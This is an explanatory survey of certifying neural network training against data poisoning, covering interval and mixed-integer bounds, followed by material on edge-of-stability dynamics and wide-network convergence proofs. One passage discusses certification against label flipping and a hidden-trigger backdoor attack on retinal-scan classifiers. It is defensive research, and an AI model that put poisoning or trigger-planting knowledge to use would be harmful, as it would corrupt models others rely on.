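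For each weight, the method keeps an interval that contains the weight's value under every allowed change to the training data. Both ends start at the initial weight. At each training step, the method first passes intervals through the network, much as interval propagation does for a range of inputs, except that the weights are intervals too. For example, multiplying a weight in [0.9, 1.1] by a value in [2, 3] gives a result in [1.8, 3.3].

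Next the program bounds the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. For a squared loss, this slope is twice the difference between the output and the right answer, so the program subtracts the interval for the right answer from the interval for the output and doubles the result. It then carries the slope's interval backwards through the layers, as in ordinary backpropagation. If a ReLU unit could be either on or off, the program uses the interval [0, 1] for its slope. This gives a range for each example's gradient with respect to each weight.

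The program must then average these gradients over the batch while allowing for the worst choice of m examples. Suppose a batch of four examples has gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 10 for one weight, and somebody may delete one example. Deleting the 10 gives the lowest possible average, 2, and deleting the 1 gives the highest, 5.

An arbitrary new example could have an unlimited gradient, so training must clip each entry of each gradient to a range [−κ, κ]. Then m new examples can add at most mκ to the sum. If no examples are replaced with arbitrary ones, the method can analyse ordinary training without clipping. Finally, the program moves the lower end of the weight's interval using the largest possible average gradient, and the upper end using the smallest.

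Once training ends, the program passes a test input through the network with these intervals as weights. If the lowest possible score of one class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change to the data could have altered the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the program can prove the prediction correct in this way. Sosnin and colleagues report that the whole procedure usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

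### Why the intervals widen

The intervals can become far too wide even when the loss is convex. Take a model with a single weight that predicts wx, trained with a squared loss on one example with input 1. Suppose the right answer y could be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and let η = 0.1. Each step gives

w_{t+1} = w_t − 0.2(w_t − y) = 0.8w_t + 0.2y.

Whatever y is, w settles at y, so the true range of w ends up 0.2 wide. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of w_t in the middle expression as unrelated numbers. It therefore adds the uncertainty in the gradient to the uncertainty in the weight, although the two partly cancel. Each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.2 and then adds 0.04, so after 50 steps the interval is about 1,820 wide.

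The real step multiplies the distance between two values of w by 0.8, while the interval calculation multiplies it by 1.2. Interval arithmetic in effect loses the benefit of convexity, because with β = 2 the factor 1.2 equals 1 + ηβ, which Hardt and colleagues need only for non-convex losses.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) describe the same problem in *FullCert*, a similar method that also allows the test input to change. Under interval subtraction, the width of a weight's interval never shrinks from one step to the next. The usual proof that gradient descent converges also no longer applies once the interval contains the best value of the weight, because the bounds no longer determine in which direction that value lies. They conclude that fewer and smaller steps give tighter bounds.

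The averaging step adds further slack in two ways. It picks the worst m examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker would have to pick one set for all the weights. It also allows m altered examples in every batch. If an attacker can choose where to put the altered examples, the certificate covers only m in the whole dataset, since they could all be in one batch.

### What the computed bounds achieve

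In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) applied Abstract Gradient Training to several tasks, including predicting household electricity use with a network of one hidden layer and 50 units. The bound on that network's squared error remained informative even when an attacker could slightly alter all the training examples. Wider or deeper networks and higher learning rates loosened the bounds. Larger batches tightened them, because a fixed number of altered examples then has less influence on the batch average.

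In an experiment on medical images, a small convolutional network was first trained to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out scans that show drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. The drusen scans were then added, and only the fully connected part of the network was retrained, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 scans per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, could be mislabelled. When an attacker could alter the images instead, certified accuracy fell below that level with about 500 altered scans and changes slightly larger than 0.02 per pixel.

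It was much harder to rule out an attack that plants a hidden trigger in the training data and also uses it on the test image. A test-time change of only 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50 per cent, even with clean training data. The same researchers also retrained the last layers of a network that steers a car from camera images, and the bounds on its error again loosened as they allowed more altered labels.

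The least favourable result for Abstract Gradient Training is a comparison with Deep Partition Aggregation on handwritten digits, where the attacker may flip labels. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training examples among 3,000 separate models and predicts the class with the most votes. Flipping m labels can change at most m votes, so the prediction cannot change if the winning class leads by more than 2m votes. This argument needs no bound on the weights. Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which Abstract Gradient Training gave the stronger guarantee, but it took seconds instead of about 20 hours and needed only one model. It also beat a second competitor, based on randomised smoothing, when the number of flipped labels was small.

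Adding and removing examples matters for privacy because a prediction that is the same with or without a person's data doesn't reveal whether those data were in the training set. In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) used the intervals to prove that individual predictions would stay the same. On retinal scans with drusen, they certified well over 90 per cent of test predictions when only a few examples could change. Lowering the clipping limit κ increased this share but made the classifier less accurate.

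They also classified film reviews as positive or negative using GPT-2, an early language model. They certified a small network with 100 hidden units and about 77,000 weights, which took GPT-2's numerical summary of each review as its input. They assumed that GPT-2's training data were public and kept its weights fixed. The classifier was almost 80 per cent accurate, and some of its predictions had certificates even when up to 50 training reviews could be added or removed. Fewer predictions had certificates as training went on, so stopping early gave a stronger guarantee.

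Training a whole network from scratch is harder to certify. Lorenz and colleagues tried this with FullCert, which allows changes to every training example and to the test input. They certified 75 per cent of test points on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-circles, for changes of up to 0.001. On images of the digits 1 and 7, they certified only 60 per cent for changes of up to 0.0001, and guessing would be right about half the time. Certified accuracy was higher when they first trained the network on 100 clean examples, and higher still when this first stage brought the network closer to its final accuracy.

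### Tighter bounds from mixed-integer programs

The intervals widen because the program does not track how the quantities depend on one another. Mixed-integer programming keeps these dependencies by writing the training run as a set of equations and inequalities. Integer variables record which examples the attacker changed and which ReLU units are on. A solver then searches for the smallest and largest values each weight can take under all the constraints together.

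Sosnin and colleagues tested this on 128 points from two half-moons. Their model had ten weights and trained for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. They could encode the whole run as a single problem, or split it into shorter stretches and compute new intervals after each one. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
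| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear approximation, whole run | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact, whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The exact method for the whole run gives intervals about 22 times narrower than interval arithmetic and takes about 1,500 times as long. Splitting the run into five-step stretches took even longer, about 15 hours, and gave wider intervals. To check the whole-run intervals, Sosnin and colleagues flipped each of the 128 labels in turn and retrained. For every weight, some flip reached the end of the computed interval, so these intervals could not be any narrower. For a problem this small, retraining 128 times would also have been a simpler way to find them. The exact method becomes more useful when the attacker can choose among too many changes to try one by one, but that also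 makes the solver's search harder.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) solves each step exactly and stores only an interval for each weight between steps. In the one-weight example, this means using 0.8w_t + 0.2y in place of the middle expression. Each step multiplies the previous width by 0.8 before adding the contribution from y, so the width settles at the correct value of 0.2. MIBP-Cert's intervals can therefore shrink during training, unlike FullCert's.

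They compared three methods on Two-Moons, using a two-layer network with 20 units per layer and only about 100 weights. The table shows the certified accuracy for three sizes of change to the training inputs.

| Method | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The exact steps do not help for small changes, but for changes of 0.01 they add about ten percentage points, and the results vary much less between runs than FullCert's. The attacker in this test could alter every training example, so Abstract Gradient Training's ability to limit how many examples change did not help.

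MIBP-Cert took about 19 seconds per pass through the data at the smallest allowed change, compared with a few hundredths of a second for the other methods. In a separate timing test, widening the layers from 20 to 30 units made one pass almost six times slower. The solver's workload also depends on the batch size and on how much the data may change. With batches of 100, it explored 116 branches in the first two steps for changes of 0.01 and 174,552 for changes of 0.1. The method cannot currently handle networks with millions of weights.

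However, the exact formulation can describe changes that a simple limit on size cannot. Lorenz and colleagues trained a network on a health survey of 714 people over 50 to predict how often they visit a doctor. Some people had not answered the questions on mental health, so the researchers allowed for every answer they might have given. They proved that 98.6 per cent of test predictions would stay the same. When they instead assumed that people might have rated their mental health one level too high, they could prove this for 91.5 per cent. These results are useful for understanding the data, even though the classifier was right only 56.3 per cent of the time.

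### What happens when real runs diverge

These results are all upper limits, so two real runs might stay much closer together than the limits allow. Experiments can measure whether they do. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to a network's weights at a chosen moment, then continued training exactly as before. Early in training, even an extremely small change reliably made the two runs diverge. This sensitivity faded rapidly as training went on.

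They changed the weights and not the data, but a replaced training example also changes the weights at the step that first uses it. In related experiments, Hardt and colleagues found that the distance between the two runs could grow much faster after the replaced example if it came at the very start of training than if it came later. The proof's assumption that the replaced example probably arrives late therefore matters in practice too.

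Some of the width of the computed intervals is therefore unavoidable. A certified interval must contain every possible outcome, so if an allowed change to the data can lead training to very different weights, no correct method can keep the interval narrow. A better solver would have removed the excess width in the one-weight example, where the true range is small, but it cannot produce narrow intervals for the early training of a deep network if the true range is already large. This fits the results above, where the stronger guarantees for images and text came from retraining the last layers of a finished network or from training a small classifier on top of one.

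### Different weights, similar functions

Two networks can have distant weights and still compute the same function, as with the rescaled |x| network. Reordering the hidden units also changes the weights but not the function. Swapping the two units of the |x| network changes its incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, a distance of about 2.8, and the output is still |x|. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so two training runs could learn the same function with very different weights.

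To separate such cases from real differences, Kwok and colleagues also compared networks after reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible. They compared the networks' internal activations and measured how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. Without reordering, the loss can rise along that line even when both networks compute the same function perfectly. In the |x| example, halfway between incoming weights of 1, −1 and −1, 1, both weights are zero, and the network outputs 0 for every input. By these measures, they found that small changes could lead training to distinct minima of the loss, so reordering does not explain all of the divergence.

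Distinct minima can give similar predictions, because a large network can usually fit the same data in many ways. But models that agree on the training data, or on data much like it, may disagree elsewhere. For example, if a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 1, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same prediction whenever the two inputs are equal, but on the input (1, 0) the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 0.

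This also limits what can be proved from intervals around the weights. Suppose one version of the training data leads to the |x| network with incoming weights 1 and −1, and another leads to −1 and 1. The narrowest intervals that cover both versions are [−1, 1] for each weight. At x = 3 both networks output 3, but the intervals also contain the weights 0 and 0, which give 0, and 1 and 1, which give 6. The certificate can therefore only show that the output is between 0 and 6. Deep Partition Aggregation avoids this problem because its certificate uses vote counts instead of weights.

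## Can the training error be guaranteed to fall at every step?

No known theorem guarantees that the training error falls at every step for networks trained in the usual way. Gradient descent lowers the training loss at every step if the steps are small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. In practice the steps are usually too large for that guarantee, and the training error can rise even while the loss falls.

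### The descent lemma

The smoothness constant β, which limited how fast two training runs could separate, also limits how far one run can step before its loss may rise. Suppose the weights move from w to w + d. If the loss kept its initial slope along the way, it would change by ∇L(w)·d. But the gradient can change by up to β times the distance covered, so after a fraction τ of the step the slope along it can have grown by up to βτ‖d‖². Over the whole step this adds at most ½β‖d‖², so

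L(w + d) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½β‖d‖².

A gradient step has d = −η∇L(w), which turns the inequality into the descent lemma:

L(w_{t+1}) ≤ L(w_t) − η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇L(w_t)‖².

The loss therefore cannot rise if η is at most 2/β. It must fall if η is below 2/β and the gradient is not zero.

The loss 5w², with a single weight w, has curvature 10, so the limit 2/β is 0.2. The gradient is 10w, and each step multiplies w by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.19 the multiplier is −0.9, so w jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it, and the loss shrinks to 0.81 of its previous value. With η = 0.21 the multiplier is −1.1, and the loss grows by a factor of 1.21. After 50 steps, the first run has cut the loss by a factor of about 38,000 and the second has raised it by a factor of about 14,000.

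With several weights, the direction of greatest curvature sets the limit on η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another, so η must stay below 0.1. At η = 0.11, the weights still approach the minimum along the flatter direction, but along the sharper one each step lands on the other side of the minimum, 1.2 times as far away, and the loss eventually grows without bound.

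The lemma does not say how low the loss will get. The guaranteed drop shrinks with the gradient, so a run can stall wherever the gradient is zero, even if the loss there is high. (Whether training must reach a loss near zero is a separate question.)

### Gradient flow and line search

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights move continuously in the direction −∇L(w), and the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L(w)‖², which is never negative, so the loss never rises. This guarantee needs no bound on the curvature, but a computer can only take steps of finite size.

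A backtracking line search makes the loss fall at every step, using steps of ordinary size, by checking each step before accepting it. The program tries a large η and computes the loss at the new weights. If the loss has not dropped by at least, say, a tenth of η‖∇L‖², the program halves η and tries again from the old weights. For the loss 5w², setting η to 1, 0.5 or 0.25 raises the loss, but 0.125 cuts it to a sixteenth and passes the check. The descent lemma implies that any η up to 1.8/β will pass, so the halving must stop, and the search does not require the value of β.

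Each check requires another pass through the whole training set. Checking the loss on a minibatch instead ensures only that the loss on that minibatch falls. At a kink in a ReLU network's loss, the gradient that the software returns may not point uphill, and then halving η may never make the loss fall.

### Why minibatches give descent only in expectation

A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single one can point elsewhere. Let V be the average squared distance between the two. Putting the minibatch step into the first inequality above and averaging over the choice of minibatch gives

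E[L(w_{t+1})] ≤ L(w_t) − η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇L(w_t)‖² + ½βη²V.

Suppose there are two training examples with losses 5(w − 1)² and 5(w + 1)², so the training loss, their average, is 5w² + 5. At w = 0.5 it is 6.25. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, a gradient step on the first example raises it to 6.51 and a step on the second lowers it to 5.61. The average of these two results is 6.06, so the loss falls in expectation, although one of the two possible steps raises it.

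Even an expected fall requires a gradient large enough to outweigh the noise term. At w = 0, the minimum, a step on either example raises the loss from 5 to 5.05. Shrinking η during training helps, because the guaranteed drop is roughly proportional to η and the noise term to η². The problem goes away if one set of weights minimises the loss on every example, since V is then zero at those weights.

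### Sharpness rises until the lemma no longer applies

Finding β and choosing η below 2/β rarely works for neural networks, even with full-batch training, and Cohen and colleagues showed why. They tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction at the current weights (formally, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising. Once it reached 2/η, it hovered at or just above that value for the rest of training. The loss then went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones. They called this regime the edge of stability.

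One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 smooth units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 2/600, the sharpness rose but stayed below the threshold of 600 until the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the sharpness crossed it during training. The weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

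A small enough η avoids this but slows training. In one comparison, a run that stayed below the threshold took 3,700 steps, while a run with a larger η took 1,000. For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training approximated gradient flow. Staying below the threshold along that whole path would need an η of less than 0.0009, although the initial sharpness suggests that 0.3 is safe.

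The sharpness also adjusts to the learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until the run was back at the edge of stability. A learning rate that is small enough for the sharpness measured at one point may therefore be too large later in training. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises. The effect is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) the sharpness usually drops at the end of training.

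An exact formula for the change in loss at each step shows what has to happen at the edge. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, replace β with D, an average of the curvature between the old weights and the new ones along the direction of the step. The inequality in the descent lemma then becomes an equality:

L(w_{t+1}) − L(w_t) = −η(1 − ηD/2) ‖∇L(w_t)‖².

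If the gradient is not zero, the loss falls if and only if D is below 2/η. D can be much smaller than the sharpness because the step may point mostly in flatter directions, so the loss can keep falling for a while after the sharpness crosses 2/η. But D depends on the loss at the new weights, so it can be used to explain a rise in the loss but not to predict one.

### How an unstable run corrects itself

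On the loss 5w², a run diverges if η is too large. Neural networks usually recover instead. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, where they trained a Vision Transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers) on part of CIFAR-10 with a squared loss and η = 0.01.

The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then started to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until they were large enough to raise the training loss. The sharpness then dropped quickly to below 200, the swings shrank, and the loss came down again. Once the swings were small, the sharpness could rise again, and similar cycles continued for the rest of training.

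Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the sudden drop in sharpness. The usual theory approximates the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is the same everywhere, so it has no way to represent a change in sharpness. They include the next term of the approximation, the third-order one. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from the centre of the oscillation, w̄, along the sharpest direction u. With S for the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

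∇L(w̄) + x S(w̄) u + ½x² ∇S(w̄).

The second term drives the oscillation, but it changes sign with x and so roughly cancels over two steps. The third term does not cancel, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley. It moves the weights against ∇S, the direction in which sharpness grows fastest, so each training step also moves them towards lower sharpness, as if by a gradient step on S with learning rate ½ηx². This effect grows with the square of the size of the swings and is negligible while they are small.

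The loss ½ba², with two weights a and b, shows the mechanism in a few steps. Near a = 0, its sharpness is b. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. Each step multiplies a by 1 − 0.1b and lowers b by 0.05a². Starting just above the threshold gives:

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 21.0 | 168 |
| 1 | −4.40 | 20.2 | 196 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 19.2 | 194 |
| 3 | −4.14 | 18.2 | 156 |

The swings in a grow only while b is above 20. They also reduce b, whichever side a is on, so after two steps b is below 20 and the swings shrink.

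Damian and colleagues analysed the case in which only one direction is unstable. In the Vision Transformer run, a second direction became unstable at about step 3,600. When more than one direction is unstable, the oscillations in different directions affect one another, and the exact path is often chaotic.

### A smoothed path on which the loss does fall

The 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues gives up on the exact path and describes its average over the oscillations. Averaging removes the second term of the gradient above, because x averages to zero. The third term remains, with x² replaced by its average, σ². The smoothed weights then follow what they call a central flow:

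dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Experiments show that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so σ² is set to the one value that holds it there, rather than derived from the details of the oscillation. In the example with a and b, suppose an extra term of −8b in the loss pushes b up by 0.8 per step. Swings of size 4 push it down by 0.8, so σ² must be 16 to keep b at 20.

The central flow is gradient flow without the component that would push the sharpness above 2/η. The remainder points downhill or is zero, so the loss along the central flow never rises. Cohen and colleagues prove this, and also that the loss falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same weights.

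The theorem covers the smoothed path, but the real weights oscillate around it. When one direction is unstable, the real training loss is on average about σ²/η higher than the loss on the smoothed path, and it may still rise at any single step.

The link between the central flow and a real run also rests on experiments, because the derivation is informal. In the Vision Transformer run, the weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow, and the predicted σ² matched the measured size of the oscillations. The predictions also held on several other architectures. They become less accurate as η grows, and large spikes in the loss can make them inaccurate, which happens more often with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The theory covers only full-batch training. The experiments are good evidence that the central flow describes such runs, but they don't guarantee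 that it will describe the next one.

### What the 2026 papers prove

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proves the most general of the recent results. It applies to any loss that has continuous second derivatives and cannot fall below some fixed value, which rules out ReLU networks unless somebody smooths the kinks. Adding up the exact formula for the change in loss over T steps gives

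Σ ‖d_t‖² (2/η − D_t) = 2(L(w_0) − L(w_T)),

where d_t is the step taken at time t. The loss can fall only so far, so the right-hand side has an upper limit. If the squared lengths of the steps add up to a large number E, D must therefore come close to 2/η, or exceed it, at some step.

The strength of this bound depends on E. Suppose η = 0.01 and the loss can fall by at most 2. If E is 0.04, then D must reach at least 200 − 4/0.04 = 100 at some step. If E is only 0.01, the bound is −200, which is vacuous. Litman presents the theorem as an explanation of why training is forced to the edge from any starting point, but the bound is weak for a run that settles down after a few short steps. The theorem also does not show how long a run stays near the edge or how the loss changes there.

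Proofs that training converges from the edge cover fewer functions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which gradient descent oscillates and then settles at a sharpness just below 2/η. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, extends such results to losses of the form l(xy), where x and y are the only two weights. This is a network with one linear hidden unit. The condition is that, at the minimum of l,

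α = 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0,

where the primes count derivatives. If η is small enough and training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, gradient descent must converge. The product xy first approaches a cycle between two values on either side of the minimum. Meanwhile x² + y², which controls the sharpness, slowly shrinks until the minimum is flat enough for the oscillation to die out.

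The function l(z) = log cosh z is smooth with its minimum at 0, and its derivatives give α = 2. If the starting sharpness is well above the threshold, Gan's formula gives a final sharpness of about 2/η − 1.5η, or 199.985 for η = 0.01. Gan also states that binary cross-entropy satisfies the condition. The plain squared loss has α = 0 and does not satisfy it.

A second paper, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026), covers any number of weights instead of two. Large networks usually have a connected set of minima rather than a single one. The theorem shows that training converges to a minimum if it starts close enough to one of them, with η exactly 2 divided by the sharpness there, provided that a quantity that generalises α is positive and the sharpness changes along the set. It also assumes that the loss has continuous fourth derivatives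 and that only one direction has the greatest curvature. The last assumption is a problem because the Vision Transformer run soon had two directions at the threshold. Gan also says that no theory yet explains why the generalised α would be positive at the minima of practical networks.

These convergence theorems guarantee where training ends up if it starts close to a suitable minimum, but they allow the loss to rise at some steps.

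The threshold can be more complicated for other optimisers. Islamov and colleagues extend their formula to methods that measure the length of a step differently, including one that underlies Muon, and find that a matching version of sharpness again hovers around 2/η or slightly above. For ordinary gradient descent on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, every run converges below the threshold and almost every run diverges above it. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that some of these other methods can have several thresholds. In one example with two weights, every run converges if η is below 4/3, but between 4/3 and 2, whether a run converges or diverges depends on where it starts.

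### When the loss falls but the error rises

A training loss that falls at every step does not guarantee that the training error falls too. *Stability for the Training of Deep Neural Networks and Other Classifiers* (Berlyand, Jabin and Safsten, 2020) gives an example with three classes. A network correctly classifies an image of the first class, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After more training, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.80 because it depends only on the probability of the right class, but the network now misclassifies the image as the second class.

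The training loss sets an upper limit on the training error. When the network misclassifies an example, it gives the right class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss on that example is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The training error therefore cannot exceed L/0.693, where L is the mean training loss. A loss of 0.07 guarantees an error of at most about 10 per cent, and if the loss never rises again, that limit holds for the rest of training.

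When the loss is higher, the training error can rise sharply even as the loss falls. In a more extreme version of the earlier two-example case, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on 99 examples and 0.001 on one more. The loss is 0.736 and the training error is 1 per cent. If the 99 probabilities fall to 0.49 while the last one rises to 0.40, the loss falls to 0.715 but the training error rises to 100 per cent. This could not happen if the 99 examples had started at 0.99. The loss would then have been about 0.079, and at most 11 of the 100 examples could later be wrong without the loss rising.

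Berlyand and colleagues prove a theorem based on this difference. They measure how well a network classifies an example by its margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. If a cluster of examples has very small margins, like the 99 at 0.51, a slight change can cause all of them to be misclassified at once. They prove that if no such cluster exists, then once accuracy is high enough, it stays high as long as the loss keeps falling. A second condition on the network's outputs gives the same kind of guarantee.

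Both conditions depend on the network's outputs during training and can't be checked in advance, so Berlyand and colleagues also derive a condition on the training data alone. It restricts small flat patches of the data, because a layer can map such a patch to nearly identical outputs, which can create a cluster of small margins. *Stability of Accuracy for the Training of DNNs* (2022) builds on this work with another condition on the training set, uniform doubling, which gives a lower bound on accuracy as the loss falls.

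The guarantee from Berlyand and colleagues allows small drops in accuracy, so it too does not ensure that the error falls at every step. It also assumes that the loss never rises, which they describe as approximately true in most practical problems. At the edge of stability, the loss does rise for short periods, and the theorem doesn't cover accuracy during them.

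## Can training be guaranteed to reach low error with the weights staying near their start?

Yes, this can be guaranteed if the network is wide enough, but the widths in the proofs are far larger than those of any network people train. In the proofs, every weight also stays close to its starting value, and networks trained that way tend to perform worse.

The descent lemma alone does not guarantee that the loss approaches zero. For example, suppose the network relu(wx), with a single weight w, is trained with a squared loss on one example with input 1 and answer 1. If w starts at −1, the output and the gradient are both 0, so the loss never rises but stays at 1.

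### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality rules out such stalls. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, at all the weights training visits,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(w) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) credits this standard form to a 2016 paper by Karimi and colleagues, and assumes a version that adds up the squared gradients of the layers.

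Suppose the network can fit its data perfectly, so L* = 0. If η is at most 1/β, the descent lemma guarantees a drop of at least ½η‖∇L‖² per step, and the PL inequality turns this into

L(w_{t+1}) ≤ L(w_t) − ½η‖∇L(w_t)‖² ≤ (1 − ημ) L(w_t).

The loss therefore shrinks geometrically. With ημ = 0.01, at most 1 per cent of the initial loss remains after about 460 steps, and at most 0.01 per cent after another 460. Optimisation researchers call this "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the loss falls linearly with the number of steps.

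The PL inequality can hold for a non-convex loss. The network abx, with weights a and b, has loss L = ½(ab − 1)² on an example with input 1 and answer 1. Its squared gradient is (a² + b²)(ab − 1)², which equals 2(a² + b²)L, so the inequality holds with μ equal to the smallest value of a² + b² during training. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero but the loss is ½, so a proof of convergence has to show that training stays away from that point.

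### The neural tangent kernel

The same calculation works for any network with a squared loss. Let u_i be the output on the i-th training example and y_i the right answer, and let L be the average of ½(u_i − y_i)². Let g_i be the gradient of u_i with respect to the weights. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the n × n matrix H with entries

H_ij = g_i · g_j.

Each entry measures how much a step that changes the output on example j also changes the output on example i. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, then

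‖∇L‖² = (1/n²)(u − y)ᵀH(u − y) ≥ (λ/n²)‖u − y‖² = 2(λ/n)L.

This is the PL inequality with μ = λ/n. For the network abx, H is the single number a² + b². If two examples have the same input, λ is zero, because the network gives both the same output whatever its weights are.

λ must still be kept away from zero throughout training, and width helps with this. Suppose the output is (a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m)x/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. Half the units start with a = b = 1 and the other half with a = 1 and b = −1, so the output starts at 0 and H starts at 2. Gradient flow then trains the network to output 1 at input 1. With 100 units, each weight moves by about 0.05 and H ends at 2.010. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.005 and H ends at 2.0001. Many small changes add up to the required output, so no weight has to move far. The network therefore stays close to its linear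 approximation around the starting weights, and H hardly changes.

### An induction that looks like a circle

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent trains the weights into the hidden units from random starting values, while the output weights stay fixed at 1 or −1. For such a network, H_ij is x_i · x_j times the fraction of hidden units that are on for both inputs.

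In the limit of infinite width, the starting kernel is a fixed matrix with smallest eigenvalue λ₀. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel, and that the smallest eigenvalue λ of a wide network's kernel starts at ¾λ₀ or more. The kernel changes only when units switch on or off for some input. If no unit's weights have moved further than a distance R proportional to δλ₀/n², few units have switched and λ is still at least ½λ₀.

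This assumes that the weights have not moved far. The bound on how far they move in turn assumes that λ has stayed large. In that case the loss shrinks geometrically, the gradients shrink with it, and all the steps together move each unit by at most

R′ = √n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ₀),

up to a constant.

The proof avoids this circularity by induction on the training steps. The geometric bound on the loss holds trivially at step 0. Suppose it has held up to step k. Then the steps so far were short enough to keep every unit within R′ of its start. If the network is wide enough that R′ is less than R, the kernel is still well conditioned, so the next step shrinks the loss by the required factor and the bound holds at step k + 1. For gradient flow, one can instead argue by contradiction. Suppose some unit reaches distance R from its start, and consider the first time this happens. The kernel was well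 conditioned until then, so the unit can have moved at most R′, which is less than R.

### How wide is wide enough?

The condition R′ < R determines the width. The theorem needs m to be at least a constant times

n⁶ / (λ₀⁴ δ³).

Squaring the condition gives a factor of n⁴ from R, n from the √n in R′, and n from the squared initial error, which is about n/δ. The inputs must have length 1 and the answers must be bounded. If η is at most a constant times λ₀/n, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/(2n). Du and colleagues define the loss as a sum over examples, so their η is n times smaller. The failure probability δ is over the random starting weights, not the draw of the data.

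For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. For inputs of length 1, λ₀ cannot exceed ½, so with δ = 0.05 the whole expression is at least 1.3 × 10²³. Real data make it larger, because a single pair of inputs one degree apart pushes λ₀ below 0.003, which raises 1/λ₀⁴ from 16 to about 1.5 × 10¹⁰. The guaranteed speed is also low. Even with λ₀ = ½ and a constant of 1 in the limit on η, the theorem only ensures that the loss halves about every 5.5 million steps.

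Du and colleagues used the simplest probability bounds and expected other bounds to reduce the required width. They also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs with random answers. The wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched, and their weights moved less, so the mechanism operates at widths a computer can handle.

If the answers are 1 and −1, every prediction has the right sign once the average loss is below 1/(2n), so the guarantee covers training error too. The guarantee holds for any bounded answers, including random ones, so it gives no bound on error on new data.

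### Buying a smaller width with an assumption about the data

In *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024) require a width that grows only like the fourth power of log T, where T is the number of training steps. They assume that the tangent kernel at the start separates the two classes with a margin γ. This means that moving the weights in some single direction would raise the score for the right answer on every training example, at a rate of at least γ. They use the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and smooth hidden units instead of relu.

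The logistic loss violates the PL inequality on separable data. Once an example is well classified, its gradient is roughly proportional to its loss, so the squared gradient shrinks like L² and eventually falls below any fixed multiple of L. The loss therefore falls more slowly, like 1/T up to logarithmic factors.

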